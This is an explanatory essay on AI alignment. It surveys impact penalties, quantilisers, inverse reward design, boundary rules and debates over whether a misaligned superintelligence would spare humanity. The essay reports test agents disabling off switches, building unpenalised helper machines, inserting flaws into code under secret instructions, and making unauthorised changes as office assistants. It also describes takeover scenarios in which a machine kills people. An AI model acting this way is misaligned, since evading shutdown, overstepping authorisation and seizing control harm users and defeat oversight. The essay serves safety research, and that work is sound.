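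| The value humanity adds has a low upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | Fussy | Good things soon approach their limit, so a tiny proportion of bad things can outweigh any further gain |
| The value humanity adds has a low upper limit, and bad things are first subtracted from good ones | Easygoing | Enough good things can make up for a lot of bad ones |

The first view is fussy largely because of scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

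The last two views differ only in whether the limit applies before or after the bad is subtracted from the good. Suppose an amount x of good adds 1 − e^(−x) to a future's value, which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, and the same amount of bad subtracts as much. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. If the limit applies to good and bad separately, the futures are worth about 0.37 and 0.99, so the second is much better. If the bad is subtracted first, both are worth more than 0.99, and the first is slightly better.

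Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the easygoing view because it implies that a tiny change can make an enormous difference to a future's value. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things is worth no more than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could make it nearly as good as possible.

Fussy views also have odd consequences. Someone who held one might have to prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems bizarre. Their survey covers only views on which any two options can be compared and the standard rules of expected utility hold, so someone who thinks that some futures can't be compared needn't accept either conclusion.

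Another objection to measuring futures this way is that a tiny fraction of an enormous amount can still be a lot. If a common-sense utopia achieves one ten-thousandth of what was possible, its hundred billion people are just as happy as they would be if nothing better had been possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a future would be wonderful in absolute terms. Their conclusion is quite different from Yudkowsky's, because nobody would miss his future of endless repetition. Someone deciding whether to protect only part of what people value should compare the result with losing everything, as well as with the best possible future.

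### Whether people could still hit a narrow target

Even if only a narrow range of futures are nearly as good as possible, people may still be likely to reach one if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

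Forethought doubts that people will come to agree about what is good and so aim at the target. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. People also haven't reflected very far yet, and their views may move far apart as they reflect more. Even if there is an objectively correct morality, it may be so strange that people who learned of it would not want to follow it.

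Trade is more promising, according to the essay. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People could also create things that satisfy both views, such as beings that are both blissful and wise. Trade works less well when each side wants all the resources for its own very specific purpose. For example, two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

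None of this helps if a machine with the wrong goal already controls the future, because whoever holds the right values needs at least some power to trade. Here the essay agrees with Yudkowsky, who thinks the future will be worthless if people give up control of it.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Forethought warns that if bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Forethought also notes that very little has been published on the problem, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

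### When partial success is worse than failure

Some futures would be worse than a universe of paperclips, which would contain no happiness but needn't contain any suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses futures with far more severe suffering than has ever existed on Earth. It notes that people already regard some lives as worse than death. Most of the seriously ill hospital patients in one survey said this about relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed, though they were mostly judging conditions they had not experienced.

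A superintelligence could cause such suffering through mind crime, for example by putting conscious simulations of people through thousands of distressing situations to see what they do. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the pain that animals have felt. It could do either without aiming to cause suffering, if its goals gave no weight to the welfare of the minds it created.

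Mind crime could happen even if the designers had protected every human being, because a machine whose goal covered only humans, or only minds sufficiently like theirs, could mistreat other minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a billion of these suffered, the suffering minds would still outnumber the people alive today by more than a million to one.

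A machine might also make programs that suffer while they work for it. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it might be useful to the machine for the same reason. Even a machine whose goal was to maximise happiness and minimise suffering might make such programs. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, so a machine that acted on this figure might send out suffering robots rather than spend time designing ones that didn't suffer.

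Other dangerous cases are near misses, in which the machine's values are mostly right but contain a serious flaw. Yudkowsky's three omissions lead to futures that are dull or empty. Leaving out welfare while keeping minds could be worse. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many conscious, hard-working, inventive minds as possible, regardless of how they feel. If anxious minds worked harder than happy ones, it would make anxious ones. Bostrom points out that nobody knows which kind would be more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects that digital workers would mostly be happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on whether happy workers happened to be the productive ones.

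A machine could also give too much weight to some values from human history, and so preserve suffering that almost everyone now wants to end. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain.

Such futures may be unlikely, partly because hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Farmers keep animals in cruel conditions because it is cheap, and might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Carl Shulman adds that if pleasure and suffering take the same resources to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure among powerful agents could leave more pleasure than suffering overall. But his argument may fail if a single machine with no compassion controls everything and stops anyone else from creating pleasure.

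This is very speculative. Nobody knows which programs could suffer, or whether a superintelligence would need conscious simulations to understand people. If suffering requires a special kind of mind, a machine may have little reason to create it. Sotala and Gloor describe ways these futures could arise and argue that the risk is high enough to deserve work, but they don't estimate the probability.

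### Failing towards emptiness

If near misses can be worse than complete failure, designers might try to ensure that a machine that goes wrong leaves the universe empty rather than full of suffering. Sotala and Gloor think it would be much easier to give a machine a goal that avoids causing vast suffering than one that captures everything people value. They suggest a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. The fallback might be to give people time to work out a better goal.

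The designers would have to agree on the tests and make sure that the machine switched goals when it should. They would also have to choose the fallback goal carefully. If that goal were to reduce suffering, a rival machine could create suffering, or threaten to, in order to control what the first machine did.

Sotala and Gloor describe a more radical proposal from 2017, in which Yudkowsky suggested that designers never give a machine a complete description of human values. If a machine had such a description, V, and tried to maximise it, a small mistake such as a misplaced minus sign could make it maximise −V instead and create the worst future it could find. The same mistake in a machine that makes paperclips would only make it avoid paperclips, because it has no description of human values. Without the complete description, a machine would lack the information it needed to identify a future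 worse than death, and a rival would find it harder to use the machine to create suffering as a threat.

The more complete a description of human values is, the worse the future an optimiser could produce if its goal were reversed. This conflicts with the lesson designers might draw from the fragility claim, which is to make the description as complete as possible because any omission might be fatal.

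Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine with a full description of what people value has a 50% chance of creating a good future and a 1% chance of creating a terrible one. A machine with a partial description has a 40% chance of creating an equally good future and no chance of creating a terrible one. Otherwise, each machine leaves the universe empty. If an empty universe is worth nothing, the partial description is better only if the terrible future is more than ten times as bad as the good future is good. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would choose the partial description, while someone who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering might well choose the full one.

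## Protecting some things without describing everything

A designer who gives a machine only a partial description of human values still has to stop it from destroying whatever the description leaves out. Researchers have proposed penalising the machine for changing the world, limiting how hard it optimises, making it unsure of its goal, and forbidding certain actions. These methods don't require a full account of what people value, but each needs something else that can be hard to supply.

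### Penalties for changing the world

An impact measure penalises a machine according to how much it changes either the world or what can still be done in it. Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot's goal doesn't include keeping the vase intact, so it walks into the vase and breaks it. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then need others for lamps, windows, and so on. An impact measure is supposed to cover all of these with a single penalty.

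In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the machine a reward at each step of

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the ordinary reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from some baseline state s′, and β sets how much this matters. An outright ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a penalty, the robot breaks the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it walks round the vase, since breaking it would save only a step or two.

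Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in what the machine can still bring about:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the machine can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose the robot can be on either side of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Once it is broken, the robot can reach only two, so d is 0.5. If β is 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points.

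A simpler measure checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline. It gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so a robot that has already broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability improves on this by penalising each broken vase, but the penalty shrinks each time. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can reach, so the first adds 0.5 to d, the second 0.25, and the tenth only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That could correct the problem, but people would have to indicate which states matter.

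The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure.

| Baseline | What the machine compares the present with | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when someone switched the machine on | The machine prevents changes that other people want |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the machine had never acted | The machine undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the machine had skipped its latest action | The machine ignores any harm that would also follow from doing nothing |

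Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. In another, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, since it would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline avoided both failures. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt, the method also compares what would happen later if the agent did nothing more.

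The stepwise baseline also has a weakness when doing nothing would cause harm. If a machine is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The machine is therefore not penalised for spilling coffee over the seats, because that is no loss compared with a crash. Designers could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but they would need a different baseline for every task.

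### Preserving what the machine could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the machine a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N in addition to its main reward R. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the machine could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then did its best, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The machine maximises

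R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, keeping the vase on display and standing in the far corner, each worth up to 10 points. Breaking the vase cuts the first goal's value to zero and doesn't change the second's, so the penalty is λ × 10/20, or half of λ.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, wrecking a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything there. A machine that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough.

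The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. A machine that disables its off switch can achieve more under nearly every goal than one that people shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. In the off-switch test, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the full version of AUP left it alone. The full version also passed the other four tests, but it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

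These agents all acted in worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced *SafeLife*, a test environment with billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing some patterns and can easily wreck others. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary reward in *SafeLife*. A neural network produced this reward by compressing what the agent saw into one number.

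Turner and colleagues compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and measured side effects by the damage to green patterns that didn't count towards the score. On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% as much damage. On a task with randomly appearing cells, it caused 39% as much and earned 11% more reward. On a harder building task, it caused 63% as much damage and earned less reward, and on a removal task it prevented about a quarter of the damage. A crude penalty for changing any cell prevented more damage on both of those tasks, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random. The agents were tested in the environments where they had trained, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave in new surroundings. AUP agents can also do damage while they are still learning.

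AUP protects the machine's abilities, and it protects people's abilities only where the two overlap. A robot that doesn't breathe could pollute the air with little loss to its own abilities, unless one of its auxiliary goals depended on clean air. Armstrong has pointed out that the machine could also build a second machine that isn't subject to the penalty and let it pursue the goal. The second machine could then restrict the first, keeping the first machine's abilities at the level the penalty compares them with.

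*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP for language models by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from weaker models. The system penalises an action according to how much its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action. It raises the penalty after each failure and lowers it after each success, which keeps the long-run failure rate close to a target that people choose.

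In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the most thorough patch was written under a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The least thorough patch was always written without that instruction and served as the baseline. Without a penalty, the system used a flawed patch for 55% of the problems and solved 29% of them. With a target of 5%, it used a flawed patch for 5.0% and solved 14.3%. Always using the least thorough patch would have solved 12%, so the penalty removed most of the benefit of using more thorough patches. In a text adventure game, a target of 15% reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

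The system can learn only from failures it detects. Overman and Bayati say that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. This is a serious limitation with a superintelligence, because its first failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

### Picking at random among the better actions

A quantiliser limits the search instead of judging its results. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The designers choose a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, for example how likely a human trader is to take it. The machine ranks all actions by its proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

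The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so to make their probabilities sum to 1 the quantiliser divides each by q. It gives every other action a probability of zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can't be negative. Then

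expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought of.

With q = 0.01, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times that of a random human strategy. Suppose one human trading strategy in 100,000 causes a crash that costs $1 billion. The expected harm of a random human strategy is then $10,000, and the quantiliser's is at most $1 million. It reaches that limit only if every strategy that causes a crash is in the top 1% by profit. A maximiser would be certain to cause a crash if the most profitable strategy caused one.

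No rule that gives the same guarantee against every possible harm scores higher on the proxy than the quantiliser. Any such rule must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and the quantiliser gives the highest-scoring actions exactly that much. Taking the best of 100 random samples from γ also stays within this limit when q is 1/100, because an action can be chosen only if it is sampled, and the chance of that is at most 100 × γ(a).

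*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even for someone who can't tell which apple is rotten. The paper also raises the problem of finding a trusted heap. The obvious way to get one is to copy people, but people sometimes do terrible things, and some ordinary actions may have enormous consequences much later. The bound gives little protection if the expected harm of the base distribution is already large.

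The limit applies to success as well. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one that does. Making success likely would require a q of about one in a million, which would raise the limit on harm to a million times the base level. Quantilisers therefore seem best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well. If profits from human trading strategies follow a normal distribution, the average of the top 1% is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Reducing q to 0.0001 raises that average only to about 4.0, but makes the limit on harm 100 times higher.

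Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. A machine that quantilises each of three successive steps with q = 0.01 may make a particular three-step plan a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The machine could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but it would then be less able to respond to events along the way.

The closest tests on current models concern softer versions of best-of-n sampling, the method Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which selecting answers more strongly by score starts to make results worse. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers working with models that control robots sampled 75 possible actions and drew one at random, with better odds for higher-scoring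 ones. Moderate settings raised the rate of safe completion by about 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without selection. Very soft selection lost most of this gain. No single setting was best for both safety and completion under every kind of scoring error, and the paper describes the protection as modest.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A machine might protect things its goal leaves out if it understood that the goal was incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that travels over several kinds of terrain. She never thinks about lava, because there is none in the places where she tests the robot. Her reward function therefore has no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes it literally will later drive into some and be destroyed.

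The paper treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she was likely to choose a function that led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate for the true reward, r*, given the proxy she wrote, is

P(r* | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | r*) × P(r*),

where P(proxy | r*) is high if following the proxy in the test environments would earn a lot of r*. A function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour in those environments, so her choice doesn't tell the robot which she meant.

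Suppose driving through lava saves the robot time worth 2 points, and it assigns equal probability to the lava itself being worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava is worth 0 on average, so uncertainty alone wouldn't stop a robot that maximised its expected reward from driving through. A robot that maximised its worst-case reward would take the long way round, because that scores 0, while the lava could score −8 (2 − 10).

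This works only if Alice's function was right for the environments she tested. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method can't prevent side effects of a reward function that was wrong in those environments. The robot must also be able to detect that lava is new. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features specified in advance. If no feature distinguishes lava from red soil, the robot won't be uncertain about driving over lava.

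Pessimistic agents apply the same caution to their beliefs about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that considers several plausible models of the world and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor. Suppose the agent gives a 90% chance to a model in which a new chemical process is worth 0.9, and 10% to a model in which it is worth nothing. The usual process is worth 0.7 in both. If the agent considers only enough models to cover 85% of the probability, the first model is enough, and it tries the new process. If it has to cover 95%, it includes both models and keeps to the usual process.

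The paper proves that, under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, even if its designers didn't think to list them. Over time, the agent also does at least about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. This is close to what someone who can't describe human values would want, since a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would be unprecedented. But the agent needs far more computation than any real machine could have. Pessimism also doesn't protect against harms with many precedents, and it could rule out some unprecedented benefits.

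*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a practical version for language models. Its method subtracts a penalty from an answer's score if the answer is unlike those the model typically produces, because the reward model is less reliable on such answers. The paper tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method works as intended only if the penalty is small for ordinary good answers and large for strange ones, but an unusually good answer may also look strange and be penalised.

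### Boundaries around people and things

Some researchers would rather protect people directly, by forbidding a machine to cross certain boundaries. Andrew Critch developed the idea in a series of essays in 2022. He divides the world into the inside of a living system, its environment, and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, through which the environment affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the environment. A person's senses are in the passive part, and the muscles that produce speech and movement are in the active part. Critch measures a violation by how much information gets in or out without passing through the boundary. Reading a letter is not a violation, because the information enters through the eyes, but using an electrode to put information directly into the brain is.

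David Dalrymple has proposed using rules of this kind to prevent catastrophes without working out what people value. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which requires a limit on the volume but no theory of good music. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, lists what a guarantee would need: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, within the model, the machine's actions meet the specification.

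A boundary rule would forbid most disasters in which a machine takes people apart for materials. It is weaker against a machine that persuades them, because a lie or a carefully chosen argument enters through the senses like any other speech. It also wouldn't stop a machine from taking all the farmland without touching anyone, unless the boundary includes the land. But if the designers make boundaries wide enough to include everything a person depends on, almost any action will cross someone's boundary. They also need an exception for consent, or no machine could perform surgery, and a machine that can induce consent could exploit that exception.

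Critch's definition is mathematically explicit, but to apply it, someone must say which parts of a detailed physical model are a person. No one yet seems to have verified a specification of human boundaries in a realistic model of the world. Researchers have made much more progress with permissions in software, where the boundaries are easier to define.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models as office assistants on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed every change the user had authorised and counted any other change the model made, apart from routine bookkeeping, as collateral damage. For example, a user might ask the assistant to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that title. The assistant should ask which one the user means. If it guesses, it has gone beyond what the user authorised,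 even if it guesses correctly.

The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests like this one, although the researchers had told the models to ask when in doubt. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though both models completed most of their tasks. More capable models released since then may do better.

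Even here, people did not always agree about where the boundary was. Three annotators checked a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and the majority agreed with the researchers' rules on 72. They reached no majority on some other changes.

Requiring confirmation before three models made changes reduced their collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Other systems enforce limits from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, which gives each use of a tool only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The paper also reports that none of the small models trained for it learned to ask for clarification when an unfamiliar task involved an ambiguous contact. Outside limits don't depend on the model's judgement,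 but someone still has to decide what each task needs.

### The nearest action the rule allows

Hibbard distrusted laws for machines because a superintelligence would search them for loopholes. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* states the problem more generally. If a machine rates X as the best plan, and its designers add a penalty that they believe covers everything like X, the machine may choose the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty. In Arbital's example, an AI aims to produce human happiness, and its designers forbid it to drug people. It might then stimulate people's brains with magnetic fields, and if the designers forbid that too, it might alter people's genes so that their bodies make the drug.

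This can happen even if the machine doesn't resent the rule. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the forbidden behaviour probably scored very highly, or the machine would not have attempted it. Similar behaviour will probably score highly too. If drugging people scores 100, altering their genes scores 99 and helping them make friends scores 60, a machine banned from drugging people will alter their genes instead.

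As with siren worlds, a stronger search is more dangerous because it is more likely to find one of the few harmful plans that a rule fails to exclude. A rule can therefore work well for years on weaker machines and then fail on a stronger one.

This objection seems very strong against lists of forbidden actions. It has some force against impact measures, since a machine can lower its measured impact without lowering its real impact by putting a vase back on the belt or building an unpenalised helper. Designers can fix each case they discover, but this is the same patching process. The objection also applies to boundary rules wherever the designers drew the boundary slightly in the wrong place.

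Quantilisers are less likely to exploit a gap in the rules because they don't look for the best way round them. They remain very unlikely to choose a plan that almost no human would try, however high it scores. Pessimistic agents treat whatever their experience doesn't cover as suspect, so even if no rule banned a new way of drugging people, it would have to look safe in every model they take seriously. A machine that used inverse reward design could treat a ban on drugs as evidence that its designers object to forced happiness in general. It would then avoid altering people's genes to make them happy, even without a second ban, provided that objection was among the goals it considered possible.

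### The cost of caution

The methods that best resist loopholes tend to restrict the machine most. In the 2019 gridworlds, an AUP agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it ended the episode, which left the agent unable to do anything else, and the penalty for that was λ, larger than the reward of 1. In *SafeLife*, agents stopped moving when the penalty was large enough. A machine that does nothing is fairly safe, but nobody would pay to build it, and people who wanted results might switch to a less cautious one.

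*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilisers and machines that accept the first good-enough action. It argues that they restrict planning on every task, dangerous or not, and does not expect their benefits to justify this. It considers training a machine only on results within a short time more promising, since this need not hinder the machine on short tasks. It cites an experiment in which such training, combined with rewards for actions an overseer approved of, prevented some multi-step reward hacking by language models.

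Protection doesn't always reduce performance much. AUP sometimes earned more reward than an agent without a penalty, and in the text adventure game, avoiding harm had almost no effect on performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a large penalty and reduce it until the machine does useful work, so that they don't deploy a machine with too small a penalty. This makes sense if useful behaviour appears before dangerous behaviour, as it might when a robot only has to cross a room without breaking a vase.

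A more ambitious task, such as ending a pandemic or redesigning a country's power grid, would require a machine to change what millions of people could do, and most impact measures can't distinguish that from damage of the same size. Designers would have to reduce the penalty on impact a long way before the machine did anything, and by then the penalty might already permit harms they had never considered. They could make exceptions for the changes they wanted, but each exception would require them to describe more of what people value.

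## Whether an indifferent machine would leave anything standing

Suppose none of these protections works, and a superintelligence indifferent to people takes control of the world. People might still survive if sparing them takes almost none of the machine's resources. If it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, it would need to leave only a small gap to keep the Earth lit. At the Earth's distance d, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr². The Earth therefore receives r²/(4d²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

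### What sparing people would cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare the Earth some sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay unless he wants what the money would buy. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine that cared about people could spare the energy to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

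People might hope to trade their labour for the sunlight they need. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky points out that this presupposes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, yet many were slaughtered because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. If a worker needs 10 kilowatts to live and a machine could do the same work with 10 watts, a superintelligence could get a thousand times as much work by using the worker's 10 kilowatts to run machines.

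A machine that spared people may lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that a machine expanding its industry as fast as possible would kill people as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. A delay matters to a machine that wants to settle space, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources it could eventually use. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, that is fewer than 20 galaxies. A machine with a use for every galaxy would still prefer to avoid that loss.

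In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI gives two more reasons why an indifferent machine would kill people. Living things contain energy it could burn, and people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten it. A commenter replied that the machine could prevent this by assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for a machine with a reason to keep people alive, but an indifferent machine has no reason to provide the guards.

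### Whether slight concern would be enough

Greenblatt agrees that a machine with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone. His case for survival needs four premises:

1. Sparing people would cost a tiny share of the machine's resources.
2. The machine probably cares slightly about existing people, or expects a reward from someone else who does.
3. It would act on this motive in a way that people would accept as survival.
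4. Nothing more important to the machine, such as winning a war, would require their deaths.

Soares and Yudkowsky accept that the machine would need only a small share of its resources to spare people, but they doubt that it would care about them at all, or in the right way. Greenblatt and Christiano think it fairly likely that the machine would care slightly about people, and worry more about wars and about killings during the takeover.

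If the machine achieves its other goals in proportion to the resources it has, it will spare people when the weight it gives their survival is larger than the share of its resources needed to spare them. A weight of a billionth would probably be enough to preserve the Earth. With a smaller weight, the machine might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. With a weight of around a trillionth, it might only scan people's brains and run them as simulations, which Greenblatt thinks would take far fewer resources than feeding their bodies.

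Christiano argues that intelligent minds may well have weights this large. In a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend more than that on a huge range of things, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they don't believe in. He expects a machine's preferences to be similarly messy, so he would not be surprised if it cared a little about the civilisation that built it. He has also argued that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, care at least slightly about weaker creatures such as cows.

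Humans are weak evidence that a machine would care about weaker creatures, because they are only one species and they also farm cows. Soares thinks that making a machine care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. Christiano answers that some concern for weak creatures evolved without anyone trying to produce it. Neither has a theory that predicts which minor preferences training will leave in a machine, so their confidence rests mostly on analogy.

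The kind of concern a machine has for people matters as much as the amount. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive if they could. A machine that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences, or prefer replacements that used fewer resources. Even a machine that wanted people to be free and get what they want could go wrong in many ways. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

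Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness look stranger than it is. Someone who tries to help weaker creatures and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else, and can always leave them alone. He doesn't think a helper needs a full account of what the creatures would want after long reflection just to avoid killing them. Soares remained sceptical, but the exchange moved him somewhat towards the view that a misaligned machine might warp people instead of killing them. Greenblatt counts drastic changes made without consent as deaths, so this concession supports his estimate less than it may seem to.

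A machine that doesn't care about people might still spare them for a reward from someone else. It might keep people, or scans of their brains, in case it later meets aliens who would pay for them. Christiano also suggests that a civilisation that had survived its own AI could simulate machines that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to the ones that behave kindly. Suppose a victorious machine thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in such a simulation, and that the reward for sparing people would be worth a thousandth of a universe. The expected reward is a billionth of a universe, which would probably make up for the resources used to spare them. These figures are invented, and the argument works only if the machine takes such reasoning seriously. Soares finds it plausible that a machine would sell brain scans to aliens, but has objected that anyone able to pay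 would have countless other things to buy.

Even a machine with a motive to spare people might kill them. If several machines are racing for resources, one that pauses for a month to spare people could lose much of its share to the others, although the total available would hardly shrink. Christiano considers such competition the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, while Soares expects one machine to win too quickly for a long struggle to develop. A machine might also be impatient, or care so little about people that it never acts to protect them. A fairly weak machine might kill billions of people just to make its takeover more likely to succeed.

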